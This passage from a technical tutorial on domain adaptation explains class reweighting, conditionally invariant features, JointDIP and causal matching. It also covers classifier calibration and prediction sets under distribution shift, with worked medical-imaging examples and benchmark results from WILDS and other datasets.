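At the referral center, 90 percent of patients are ill, compared with 50 percent in the source, so the weights are 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. The reweighted source readings have the same distribution as the target readings, so aligning them changes nothing and the error stays at 2.3 percent. Matching the means without weights raised the error to 31 percent.

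During training, Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights from the network's own confusion matrix and use them in both the classification loss and the alignment loss. Inverting an estimated matrix can be unstable, so they choose the non-negative weights that bring $Cw$ as close as possible to $\mu$ and imply class proportions that add up to 1. They modified three adversarial methods this way, including DANN, and report that the modified versions outperformed the originals, especially when the class proportions differed greatly.

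Generalized label shift also comes with a guarantee. If it holds, a classifier $h$ that uses only $\phi(X)$ is wrong about each class equally often in source and target. Its overall error in either domain is an average of these class error rates, so it cannot exceed the highest one, and

$$R_s(h) + R_t(h) \le 2\,\max_y P_s\big(h(X)\neq y \mid Y=y\big)$$

The classifier in the first example misclassifies 10 percent of positives and 20 percent of negatives. If those rates are the same in the target domain, its target error is at most 20 percent whatever the class proportions. Computing the right side of the inequality requires only source labels.

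Reweighted alignment does not ensure that generalized label shift holds, however. As with relaxed alignment, reversing the sign of every reading at the referral center is a counterexample. The source classifier then calls about 12 percent of the patients there ill, so the confusion matrix gives an estimate of 10 percent ill and weights of 0.2 for ill patients and 1.8 for healthy ones. With these weights, the source readings match the reversed target readings exactly, but the classifier is wrong about 97.7 percent of the patients. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that alignment with the true weights is sufficient if each class occupies its own region of the representation and that region is the same in both domains. This condition excludes the reversal by assumption, and checking it requires target labels.

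### What several sources add

With one labeled source, we cannot check whether a feature is stable given the class. With several, we can at least compare them with each other. Wu and colleagues define conditionally invariant components as features $\phi(X)$ for which

$$P_1(\phi(X)\mid Y=y) = \dots = P_M(\phi(X)\mid Y=y) = P_t(\phi(X)\mid Y=y) \qquad \text{for every class } y,$$

where $1,\dots,M$ are the sources. We can test every equality except the last. Such features arise naturally when the class causes the covariates and the mechanism behind some of them is the same everywhere, as with a cough that accompanies a disease in every hospital.

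Stability across the sources is better evidence when there are more sources. Wu and colleagues analyze a model in which each domain shifts the average covariates of a class only along certain directions. The number of sources has to grow at least in proportion to the number of directions, and the target's shift has to resemble shifts that occurred among the sources. In one of their simulations, a linear model trained to use stable features had a target error 22 percentage points above its source error with two sources, and 1 point above with eleven. But adding an unrelated source can hurt, because there may then be no useful feature that is stable across all the sources.

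### The conditional invariance penalty

The basic algorithm, which predates their paper, learns a representation $\phi$ and a final predictor $g$ by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} R_m(g\circ\phi) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{LM^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{m\neq m'} D\big(P_m(\phi(X)\mid Y=y),\; P_{m'}(\phi(X)\mid Y=y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the number of classes and $D$ is a distance between distributions, such as maximum mean discrepancy or the squared difference in means. The first term is the average source error. The second is the conditional invariance penalty (CIP), which compares patches from different hospitals separately for the tumor and normal classes. The algorithm doesn't use target data, so it cannot respond to a change in class proportions.

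Wu and colleagues add this correction in a version they call importance-weighted CIP:

1. Train a classifier with the penalty.
2. For each source, compute the classifier's confusion matrix and combine it with the classifier's predictions on the unlabeled target cases to estimate the class weights.
3. Train a new representation and predictor with the same penalty, this time weighting the source errors by class.

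The order matters because the confusion-matrix method is valid only if the classifier's error rates for each class carry over to the target. They do for a classifier built on conditionally invariant components, but may not for an ordinary one. For any classifier on a representation $\phi$, the target error is provably at most the weighted source error plus two terms, one for errors in the weights and one for the remaining differences between source and target given the class. We can't measure either term without target labels.

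They tested the weighting on simulated data with nine covariates, three of which were stable. The share of positives fell from 50 percent in the sources to 10 percent in the target. Weights from an ordinary classifier gave a target accuracy of 54 percent, the penalty without weights gave 76 percent, and the two together gave 90 percent. Always predicting "negative" would also give 90 percent. The combined model's accuracy on the evenly divided sources was only 50 percent, so it must have predicted "negative" for almost every case. The experiment shows that stable features improved the estimates of the class proportions, but not that the final model could pick out positive cases.

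### Joint alignment

A model trained with the penalty can be too cautious. It discards every feature that varies between any two sources, even one that would work well in the target. Ordinary alignment of a source with the target can find such features, but it may also choose a label-flipping one. JointDIP tries to get the benefit without the risk:

1. Learn conditionally invariant components $\phi_{\text{inv}}(X)$ from the labeled sources with the penalty.
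2. Train a new representation $\phi$ and predictor $g$ to minimize the source error plus a penalty on the distance between the source and target distributions of the pair $(\phi(X), \phi_{\text{inv}}(X))$.
3. If the class proportions have changed, estimate class weights from the classifier of step 1 and use them in step 2.

In the chest X-ray example, the cough can serve as $\phi_{\text{inv}}$, and the printed mark is the label-flipping feature. Let $a_1$ and $a_0$ be the shares of ill and healthy patients with the mark at some hospital. As before, half of the patients are ill, 90 percent of ill patients and 10 percent of healthy ones cough, and the cough and the mark are independent within each class, so

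$$P(\text{mark}) = \tfrac12(a_1 + a_0), \qquad P(\text{mark and cough}) = \tfrac12(0.9\,a_1 + 0.1\,a_0)$$

Ordinary alignment matches only the first quantity, which is the same whether $a_1$ and $a_0$ are 0.8 and 0.2 or the reverse. Joint alignment matches both quantities, and since two equations determine two unknowns, $a_1$ and $a_0$ must be the same in source and target. The mark fails because the second quantity is 37 percent in the source and 13 percent in the target.

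Wu and colleagues prove a general version for linear representations. They assume equal class proportions, covariates that equal a class average plus noise, and the same noise distribution in every domain. If no two classes have the same average $\phi_{\text{inv}}$, perfect joint alignment makes $\phi$ conditionally invariant. The resulting classifier is at least as accurate in the target as the best classifier that uses $\phi_{\text{inv}}$ alone.

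The protection is weaker when the stable component is only weakly related to the class. If 55 percent of ill patients and 45 percent of healthy ones coughed, the share of patients with both signs would be 26.5 percent in the source and 23.5 percent in the target. This difference could easily go undetected in a small sample, and a training procedure that balances alignment against source error might tolerate it. If the relationship between cough and illness changed in the target, joint alignment could favor the wrong feature.

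### Results on images

Wu and colleagues tested these methods on four image collections. For MNIST, they rotated the handwritten digits by a different angle in each domain, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They also added a white bar to 90 percent of the images of one class and 10 percent of the other in the main source, and reversed these percentages in the target. For CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, the task was to recognize smiles. In the hardest version, the correlation between smiling and a slightly open mouth was 0.9 in the main source and −0.9 in the target, and the correlation between smiling and color photographs also varied.

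Camelyon17 and DomainNet have natural shifts. DomainNet contains pictures in six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings. The task there was to tell furniture from mammals, with each style as the target in turn. The table gives target accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs and, for DomainNet, also over the six targets.

| Test | Source-only | CIP | Ordinary alignment | JointDIP |
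|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, reversed bar | 87.8 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, strong reversal | 77.7 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| CelebA, weaker reversal | 90.3 | 83.7 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| Camelyon17, separate unlabeled patches | 70.3 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| Camelyon17, test patches without labels | 70.3 | 71.1 | 88.7 | 91.9 |
| DomainNet | 80.5 | 80.3 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

JointDIP had its clearest advantage on CelebA when the reversal was strong, which is the problem it was designed for. With a weaker reversal, it did no better than ordinary alignment or the source-only model. In a third CelebA test, where the link between smiling and color varied less between domains, JointDIP reached 88.7 percent, while Group DRO, which uses no target data, reached 91.6 percent.

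When half of the digits 0–4 were also missing from the MNIST target, adding class weights raised JointDIP's accuracy from 91.5 to 93.4 percent. In three CelebA tests, the share of smiling faces changed but no feature reversed. Ordinary alignment with class weights reached about 95 percent accuracy in these tests, about one point higher than both unweighted alignment and the source-only model.

On Camelyon17, the choice of unlabeled data mattered more than the choice between ordinary and joint alignment. The benchmark provides 600,000 unlabeled patches from the target hospital, but they come from different slides than the test patches, and most contain no tumor, whereas half of the test patches do. Replacing them with the 85,000 test patches, without their labels, improved ordinary alignment by 7.5 points and JointDIP by 9.2. This fits the theory, since alignment should do better when the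 classes are balanced in both domains, but the slides may also differ in other ways. With the 600,000 patches, JointDIP's 1.5-point advantage over ordinary alignment is well within the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 5 to 8 points. Both alignment methods were also trained on images with randomly altered colors, but CIP was not. This could explain part of their lead over CIP, because stain color differs so much between hospitals.

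The DomainNet average hides large differences between targets. JointDIP was about 6 points more accurate than ordinary alignment on paintings (86.5 against 80.4 percent) but almost 10 points less accurate on infographics (66.0 against 75.9), where ordinary alignment's results varied a lot between runs. CIP alone was no better on average than the source-only model.

In the tests on MNIST, CelebA and DomainNet, Wu and colleagues also used 10 percent of the target labels to choose settings such as the weight on alignment. Unsupervised adaptation doesn't allow this. For CelebA, that is 2,000 labeled photographs. They found that a large weight could make ordinary alignment rely on the reversed bar in MNIST, and someone without target labels might have chosen such a weight. They chose the settings for Camelyon17 on a separate validation hospital, so those results are closer to what a new hospital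 could expect.

### A feature that is stable in every source

Even a feature with exactly the same distribution given the class in every source can fail in a new domain. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, construct an example with two covariates,

$$X_1 = Z + a, \qquad X_2 = a,$$

where $a$ is a fixed offset in each domain and $Z$ is a hidden quantity that determines the class. A case is in class 1 if $Z$ is at least 0. Within each class, $Z$ is uniform over these ranges:

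| Domain | Offset $a$ | $Z$ in class 1 | $Z$ in class 0 | $X_1$ in class 1 | $X_1$ in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Source 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

The offsets and the ranges of $Z$ cancel out, so $X_1$ has the same distribution given the class in both sources. The rule "predict class 1 if $X_1$ is at least 1.5" is right for every source case, and its conditional invariance penalty is zero. In the new domain, it correctly classifies all of class 0 but only a quarter of class 1, so its accuracy is 62.5 percent. The difference $X_1 - X_2$ recovers $Z$ and would correctly classify every case in all three domains. But its penalty is positive, because the distribution of $Z$ within each class differs between the sources.

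$X_1$ is not a conditionally invariant component as Wu and colleagues define it, since its distribution given the class changes in the new domain. The example therefore doesn't contradict their theorems, but it shows that two sources can be too few to find the right feature. It also shows a limit of the assumption itself, because a method that requires a stable $P(Z\mid Y)$ will reject the best feature here, even though its $P(Y\mid Z)$ is the same in every domain. This can easily happen with real data. Handwriting varies between groups of people, for instance, so the shapes of a given digit may vary between domains even though each shape still indicates the same digit.

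Class weights would make matters worse. The rule assigns 12.5 percent of cases in the new domain to class 1 and makes no mistakes in the sources, so the confusion-matrix method would estimate the share of class 1 as 12.5 percent, when it is 50 percent. Unlabeled cases from the new domain would give some warning, because a quarter of them have values of $X_1$ between 1 and 2, where neither source has any cases.

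Mahajan and colleagues also trained neural networks on artificial data with one simple feature and one more complicated one. The complicated feature had the same relation to the class everywhere. The simple one was perfectly reliable in the first source, but had noise added in 10 percent of cases in the second and in every case in the target. All the networks were at least 94 percent accurate on both sources. On the target, three methods that align features within each class reached 56 to 65 percent, their counterparts that ignore the classes reached 53 to 63 percent, and the source-only model reached 58 percent. The stable feature had a similar distribution in both sources, so the earlier explanation doesn't apply. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the simple feature first and kept it because it nearly satisfied the alignment penalty.

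Their alternative is to give the same representation to different versions of the same object, such as one person photographed from two angles. On the artificial data, they matched cases with the same value of the stable feature, which raised target accuracy to 78 percent but required knowing the stable feature in advance. With real images, the matches can come from repeated photographs or artificially altered copies. Two scans of the same tissue slide on different machines would also work, since any difference between them must come from the machines.

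## Why wrong predictions on target data can look confident

Classifiers usually output a probability along with each predicted class, and people use it to decide which predictions to check. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes medical imaging applications in which a physician reviews the images with low-confidence predictions. The physician would not review an image with a wrong but high-confidence prediction.

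### Confidence and calibration

For each class $i$, a neural network computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A model is calibrated in a domain if its confidence matches its accuracy there. For example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right.

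The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). We sort $n$ labeled cases into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin $m$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases fall in a bin with an average confidence of 95 percent, and the model is right about 450 of them. Its accuracy in this bin is 75 percent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points. If the other 400 fall in a bin with an average confidence of 70 percent and an accuracy of 65 percent, the ECE is $0.6\times 20 + 0.4\times 5 = 14$ percentage points.

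A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If half of a hospital's patients are ill, a model that gives everyone a 50 percent chance of illness is perfectly calibrated there.

### A probability about the source

A model trained on source labels learns to approximate $P_s(Y\mid X)$, so its probabilities describe the source. In the example of dark and pale tissue patches, the rule "predict $Y=X$" is right 90 percent of the time in the source, and a calibrated model gives every prediction a confidence of 90 percent. In world A, where the source relation still holds, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the target is zero. In world B, where the relation is reversed, only 10 percent of the predictions are right and the ECE is 80 points. The confidences are the same in both worlds, so they can't be used to tell which world the target is in.

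Confidence can be much higher than that. In the scanner example, readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 around $-1$ for healthy patients and $+1$ for ill ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of illness at reading $x$ are $e^{8x}$ to 1. The new scanner adds 3 to every reading, so a typical healthy patient has a reading of 2, and the model puts the odds of illness at about 9 million to 1. Those odds are correct for the old scanner, so more source data would only confirm them. An omitted variable can have a similar effect. The heating model gave large houses an 83 percent chance of a high bill, but the true rate was 27 percent.

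Under covariate shift, a model that outputs the exact $P(Y\mid X)$ for every case stays calibrated in any target. But a model can be calibrated in the source without being exact, because calibration only concerns averages over cases with the same confidence. In the example of sharp and blurred scans, the model is correct on 90 percent of source cases but only 75 percent of target cases. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 90 percent, it is calibrated in the source but has an ECE of 15 points in the target. If its confidence instead matches its accuracy on each type of scan, 95 percent for sharp and 70 percent for blurred, it is calibrated in both the source and the target.

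Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state the general condition. Under covariate shift, accuracy at confidence $c$ carries over to the target exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[P(\hat Y = Y\mid X)\,\big|\,\text{confidence}=c\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[P(\hat Y=Y\mid X)\,\big|\,\text{confidence}=c\big]$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class. This can hold even if the covariate distributions differ. In their example, the covariate is centered at $-0.5$ in the source and at $0.5$ in the target, but the model's outputs and the true probabilities are both symmetric around 0. The model is equally miscalibrated in the two domains.

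In practice, calibration often gets much worse on target data. Dong, Jiang and Yang trained image classifiers with a loss that improves calibration on the source, then measured ECE in both domains. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Source | Target | ECE in source | ECE in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS and SVHN digits | MNIST digits | 1.54 | 16.2 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 3.84 | 22.3 |
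| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same 1,000 classes | 1.47 | 55.8 |

If the gap for ImageNet is due to overconfidence, the usual problem with neural networks, the model was right about at most 44 percent of the sketches. A plausible explanation is that the sketches look very different from anything in the training data. Concept shift is unlikely, since people would mostly agree on what a sketch shows.

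### Far from the training data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as the same units are active, the whole network is a linear function of the covariates. If we move away from the data in a straight line by multiplying $x$ by an ever larger number $t$, the set of active units eventually stops changing. From then on, the logit of class $i$ is

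$$z_i = t\,(v_i\cdot x) + a_i$$

with fixed $v_i$ and $a_i$. Unless the leading logits grow at the same rate, the gap between them increases in proportion to $t$, and the confidence approaches 100 percent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that this happens almost always.

The simple scanner model can also make overconfident predictions. Suppose a metal implant produces a reading of 10, which is 18 standard deviations above the average for ill patients. The source data contain no similar reading, but the formula gives odds of illness of $e^{80}$ to 1.

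Confidence can't become arbitrarily high on images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). It can still be far too high, and Hein and colleagues propose training the network to have low confidence away from the training data. They report that this works well without increasing the error on the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the model and proves that, far from the training data, this class's probability dominates those of the original classes.

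These remedies help only when target cases look different from source cases. A reading of 2 from the new scanner wouldn't trigger either remedy, because ill patients sometimes get the same reading on the old scanner.

### Confidence after alignment

Alignment makes target cases look like source cases, and a trained classifier is confident about most source cases. Suppose the new scanner adds 1 to every reading instead of 3, so healthy patients average 0 and ill ones 2. The healthy patients now lie around the decision boundary at 0, where confidence is low. Replacing each reading $x$ with either $x-1$ or $1-x$ makes the target readings match the source distribution exactly, but $1-x$ swaps the classes, so the classifier becomes confident in wrong predictions.

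| Target readings | Share with confidence below 90% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 21% | 75% |
| Aligned by $x-1$ | 7% | 97.7% |
| Aligned by $1-x$ | 7% | 2.3% |

Both transformations move target cases away from the decision boundary and into the dense parts of the source distribution. The swapped version misclassifies almost every target case, but its confidences have exactly the same distribution as those of the correct version.

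We can calculate the resulting overconfidence. If a representation has the same distribution in both domains, so does the model's confidence. For a model that is calibrated in the source, the average confidence in both domains is therefore its source accuracy, $1-R_s$. Its target accuracy is $1-R_t$, so

$$\text{average confidence in target} - \text{accuracy in target} = R_t - R_s$$

The target ECE is at least the absolute value of this difference. At the referral center, where 90 percent of patients are ill, matching the distributions exactly gave a target error of 40 percent and a source error of 2.3 percent, so the model was overconfident by about 38 points.

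Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, found a related pattern in real images. They compared a source-only model with several adapted ones on 12 source-target pairs from Office-Home, a collection of images in four styles. The more accurate adaptation methods also had a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Alignment that raised confidence faster than accuracy would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't show whether target cases had moved into the wrong clusters.

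### Training on the model's own predictions

Many adaptation methods also train on the model's own predictions for target cases. A pseudo-label is a predicted class that the method treats as the true label, often only when the model's confidence is high. Entropy minimization adds the average entropy of the predicted probabilities to the loss, which pushes those probabilities toward 0 or 1.

Both methods usually reinforce whatever the model already predicts. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives a target case an 80 percent probability of being ill. Let $p$ be that probability and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log odds, here about 1.39. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the change in $z$ is

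- $\eta(1-p) = 0.20\,\eta$ with the pseudo-label "ill"
- $\eta\,z\,p(1-p) \approx 0.22\,\eta$ with entropy minimization
- $-\eta p = -0.80\,\eta$ with the true label, if the patient is healthy

So both methods increase the model's confidence in "ill" even if the patient is healthy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection across domains, describes how this can become a loop in which noisy pseudo-labels bias the representation, which then produces noisier pseudo-labels.

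These methods can still help. A network's parameters affect many cases at once, so if most pseudo-labels in a cluster are right, training on them can also correct the others. Entropy minimization favors a boundary in the sparse region between clusters, which is often where the classes separate. With the scanner that adds 1, subtracting a constant $c$ from each reading gives fairly low entropy at the correct value, $c=1$. But a very large negative $c$ brings the entropy almost to zero by classifying everyone as ill with near certainty. Ruling that out requires source labels or an assumption about the class proportions.

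*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of pseudo-labels for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel of an image. A hard pseudo-label is the single most probable class, and a soft one keeps the probabilities of all classes. The experiment used the DAFormer adaptation method, with images from a video game as the source and street photographs from Cityscapes as the target. Calibration was worse with hard labels, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.6 points, compared with 8.6 for soft labels. But hard labels gave much better segmentation, with a 68.3 percent overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 61.3 percent for soft labels. Overlap here is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

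Li and colleagues argue that hard and soft labels would be equivalent on average if the model were perfectly calibrated, so the difference in performance must come from miscalibration. But their proof averages over labels drawn at random according to the true probabilities, whereas an actual hard pseudo-label is always the most probable class. If 70 percent of a certain kind of pixel are road, all of them get the label "road", and training pushes the confidence toward 100 percent. Hard labels can therefore create overconfidence even when the model producing them is perfectly calibrated.

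Their experiments don't track whether particular errors gain confidence during training, but they show that adaptation can improve calibration overall, unlike in the Office-Home experiments. The table gives DAFormer's ECE in percentage points. SYNTHIA is another set of synthetic images, and ACDC contains street scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Adapted | Trained with target labels |
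|---|---|---|---|
| Video game to Cityscapes | 21.0 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | 27.1 | 18.7 | 6.3 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | 32.7 | 22.8 | 12.6 |

These results are consistent because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. It falls if adaptation raises accuracy more than confidence and rises if the reverse happens. The adapted models were still much worse calibrated than models trained on target labels, although the difference was proportionally smaller on ACDC.

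ECE can also hide very confident errors. When Li and colleagues adapted a model from microscope images of rat tissue to images of human tissue, the ECE barely changed, from 20.7 to 19.8 points, but the log loss nearly doubled, from 0.83 to 1.60. Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. It is 4.6 when the model gives the true class a probability of 1 percent, and 9.2 when the probability is 0.01 percent. The Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, improved from 0.62 to 0.41. Most likely, the adapted model made fewer errors but was much more confident in some of those that remained.

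### Calibrating without target labels

The standard way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before converting the logits into probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. Temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. With two classes, $T=2$ lowers a confidence of 90 percent to 75 percent, because it halves the log odds from $\ln 9$ to $\ln 3$.

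We normally choose the temperature $T$ using held-out labeled cases from the domain where we will use the model. Wang and colleagues instead use labeled source cases weighted by their density ratio. In the scan example, the weighted source accuracy is 75 percent, so the method chooses $T=2$, which correctly lowers the model's confidence from 90 to 75 percent. The method assumes covariate shift, overlap between source and target, and accurate weights. If concept shift had lowered the target accuracy to 60 percent, the method would still choose $T=2$ and leave the model 15 points overconfident.

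Errors in the weights can be large. Wang and colleagues estimate the weights with a source-versus-target classifier. They show that if no weight exceeds $M$, the mean squared error of the weights is at most $(M+1)^4$ times that of the classifier's probabilities, a factor of 625 for $M=4$. Their method includes corrections to reduce bias and variance.

Alignment also makes it harder to estimate target accuracy by weighting source examples. If we compute the weights from perfectly aligned features, every weight is 1, and the weighted source accuracy equals the ordinary source accuracy. Penso found something similar in an Office-Home task with artworks as the source and clip art as the target. The source images that most resembled the target were about as easy for the model as the others, so giving them more weight could not reveal the lower target accuracy.

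*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (2024) criticizes weighted methods for using the target cases only to compute weights. Computing a model's confidence on target cases requires no labels, so only the accuracy is missing. Penso's method fills it in as follows:

1. Sort the source cases into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each bin.
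2. Estimate the overall target accuracy without target labels, and divide it by the source accuracy.
3. Multiply the accuracy in every source bin by this ratio to estimate the accuracy in the corresponding target bin.
4. Choose the $T$ that brings the confidences in the target bins closest to these estimates.

For example, if the source accuracy is 90 percent and the estimated target accuracy is 60 percent, the ratio of target to source accuracy is 2/3. A bin with 99 percent accuracy in the source should then have 66 percent in the target. The method assumes that this ratio is the same in every bin and that the estimate of overall target accuracy is right, which requires further assumptions about the shift.

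Penso compared these methods on nine Office-Home tasks, using a version of ECE that puts the same number of cases in each bin. The table gives average errors in percentage points for two adversarial methods, DANN and CDAN+E.

| Choice of temperature | DANN | CDAN+E |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Source labels, unweighted | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| Source labels, weighted (Wang and colleagues) | 29.6 | 22.1 |
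| Estimated target accuracy | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| True overall target accuracy | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Target labels | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The weighted method did worse than unweighted scaling for both networks. Penso's method, which uses the estimated accuracy, did much better, but it has an advantage here because it minimizes nearly the same measure that the table reports. Its lead over unweighted scaling was smaller on log loss (2.26 against 2.37 for DANN). For CDAN+E, the average temperature was 2.86 with target labels, 2.50 with Penso's method and 1.57 with the weighted method, which therefore left the model too confident.

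Dong, Jiang and Yang instead train an additional output of the network to estimate how likely each class is given the covariates. They then train the network so that source and target cases with the same confidence also have the same average estimate. This avoids density ratios, but it assumes that $P(Y\mid X)$ is unchanged and that estimates learned from source labels are accurate for target cases.

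In the paper's hardest digit test, with handwritten digits as the source and SVHN house numbers as the target, a small network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 61.9 points before calibration. Ordinary temperature scaling gave 61.3, the weighted method 63.7 and the paper's own method 21.5. Calibrating with target labels gave 1.0. The paper's method is a large improvement, but it still leaves the model far from calibrated, with an average gap of about 21 points between confidence and accuracy.

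### Prediction sets

Instead of a probability, a model can output a set of classes or an interval that should contain the true response at a stated rate, such as 90 percent. Conformal prediction can build these sets and intervals from any model, even a badly calibrated one. For a numerical response, we measure the model's absolute error on held-out labeled cases and choose a cutoff $q$ that about 90 percent of those errors don't exceed. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus $q$. With 999 held-out cases, $q$ is the 900th smallest error.

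If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and ties between errors are negligible, Penso gives the guarantee for a target rate of $1-\alpha$ as

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(Y\in\text{set}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 999 held-out cases, coverage is between 90 and 90.1 percent. This is an average over all cases, so coverage may be lower for some kinds of patients.

Covariate shift changes the average coverage of a prediction interval. Suppose a model measures tumor width, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter on sharp scans and 3 millimeters on blurred ones. In the source, where 80 percent of scans are sharp, an interval of ±2.4 millimeters covers 90 percent of the true widths. In the target, where 80 percent are blurred, the same interval covers only about 65 percent.

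In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct this by weighting the held-out errors by their density ratios before choosing $q$. Here the interval becomes ±4.6 millimeters, which restores the 90 percent coverage. The coverage guarantee requires covariate shift and known weights. If the weights are estimated, coverage also depends on their accuracy.

Concept shift breaks the guarantee. Suppose the response at each covariate value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts its source mean correctly. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 in each direction. If the mean then rises by 2 in the target, the coverage is

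$$\Phi(1.645-2) - \Phi(-1.645-2) \approx 0.36$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. The covariates may have the same distribution as before, in which case every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. The intervals are exactly as narrow as they were in the source.

Defenders of conformal prediction can reply that robust versions handle this if we specify how large the shift may be. In 2020, Maxime Cauchois and colleagues proposed one that maintains coverage for every target within a chosen distance of the source. In the normal example, we can allow for a change in the mean of up to 2 in either direction by widening the interval until it covers 90 percent in the worst case.

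| Largest shift allowed for | Interval | Coverage with no shift | Coverage with a shift of 2 | Coverage with a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.6 | 90% | 36% | 9% |
| 1 | ±2.3 | 98% | 61% | 24% |
| 2 | ±3.3 | 99.9% | 90% | 61% |

Allowing for a shift of 2 doubles the width of every interval, even if the mean hasn't changed. Coverage still falls to 61 percent if the actual shift is 3. Choosing a sensible allowance requires target labels or knowledge of how much the response could have changed, because unlabeled target cases would look the same in all three columns.

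## Whether adaptation beats the unadapted model in practice

Benchmark designers have target labels, so they can check directly whether an adapted model is more accurate on the target than an unadapted one. The results vary widely between datasets and depend on which unadapted model they compare against.

### Negative transfer and the choice of baseline

Negative transfer occurs when an adapted model has a higher target risk than its baseline:

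$$R_t(h_{\text{adapted}}) > R_t(h_{\text{baseline}})$$

The usual baseline is the source-only model. For a fair comparison, the source-only and adapted models need the same network, pretraining and data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as altered colors).

On Camelyon17, whether adaptation appears to help depends on whether the baseline uses augmentation. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect tumor in patches from a new hospital. The source-only model reached 70.8 percent accuracy without augmentation and 82.0 percent with it. CORAL, also with augmentation, reached 77.9 percent. This is negative transfer, because CORAL is 4 points worse than the augmented source-only model, which is the fair baseline. Comparing it with the unaugmented model would instead suggest a 7-point gain.

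These numbers are also a reason to doubt the 11-point lead that ordinary alignment had over the source-only model in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, because altered colors may account for most of it.

An adapted model can beat its source-only baseline and still not be worth using if another available model does better. A hospital with a few labeled scans should also compare the adapted model with one trained on those scans alone. If a general pretrained model can do the task without any source data, the adapted model has to beat that too. CLIP, for example, learned from images paired with text on the internet, and it can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. The survey *Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains* (2025) reports that CLIP used in this way easily outperforms various adaptation methods built on image-only networks.

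### Eight datasets with realistic shifts

Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled cases to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They compared source-only training with three kinds of methods:

- Alignment, by DANN or CORAL.
- Self-training on pseudo-labels. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update the pseudo-labels continually. Noisy Student finishes training one model, uses it to label the unlabeled cases, trains a new model on all the data, and repeats.
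- Pretraining on the unlabeled cases, followed by ordinary training on the source. For images they used SwAV, which learns to put altered versions of an image in the same cluster. For text they used masked language modeling, in which the network predicts hidden words.

Every method was tuned on labeled data from separate validation domains, such as another hospital. The table gives results on the target domain. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the model flags). Macro F1 is the average F1 score over classes.

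| Task and measure | Source-only | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos (macro F1, %) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Tumor in tissue patches (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellite images (accuracy in worst region, %) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wealth from satellite images (correlation × 100) | 49 | 36 | 33 | 42 | 45 |
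| Wheat heads in field photos (accuracy, %) | 50.5 | – | – | 49.3 | – |
| Biological activity of molecules (average precision, %) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
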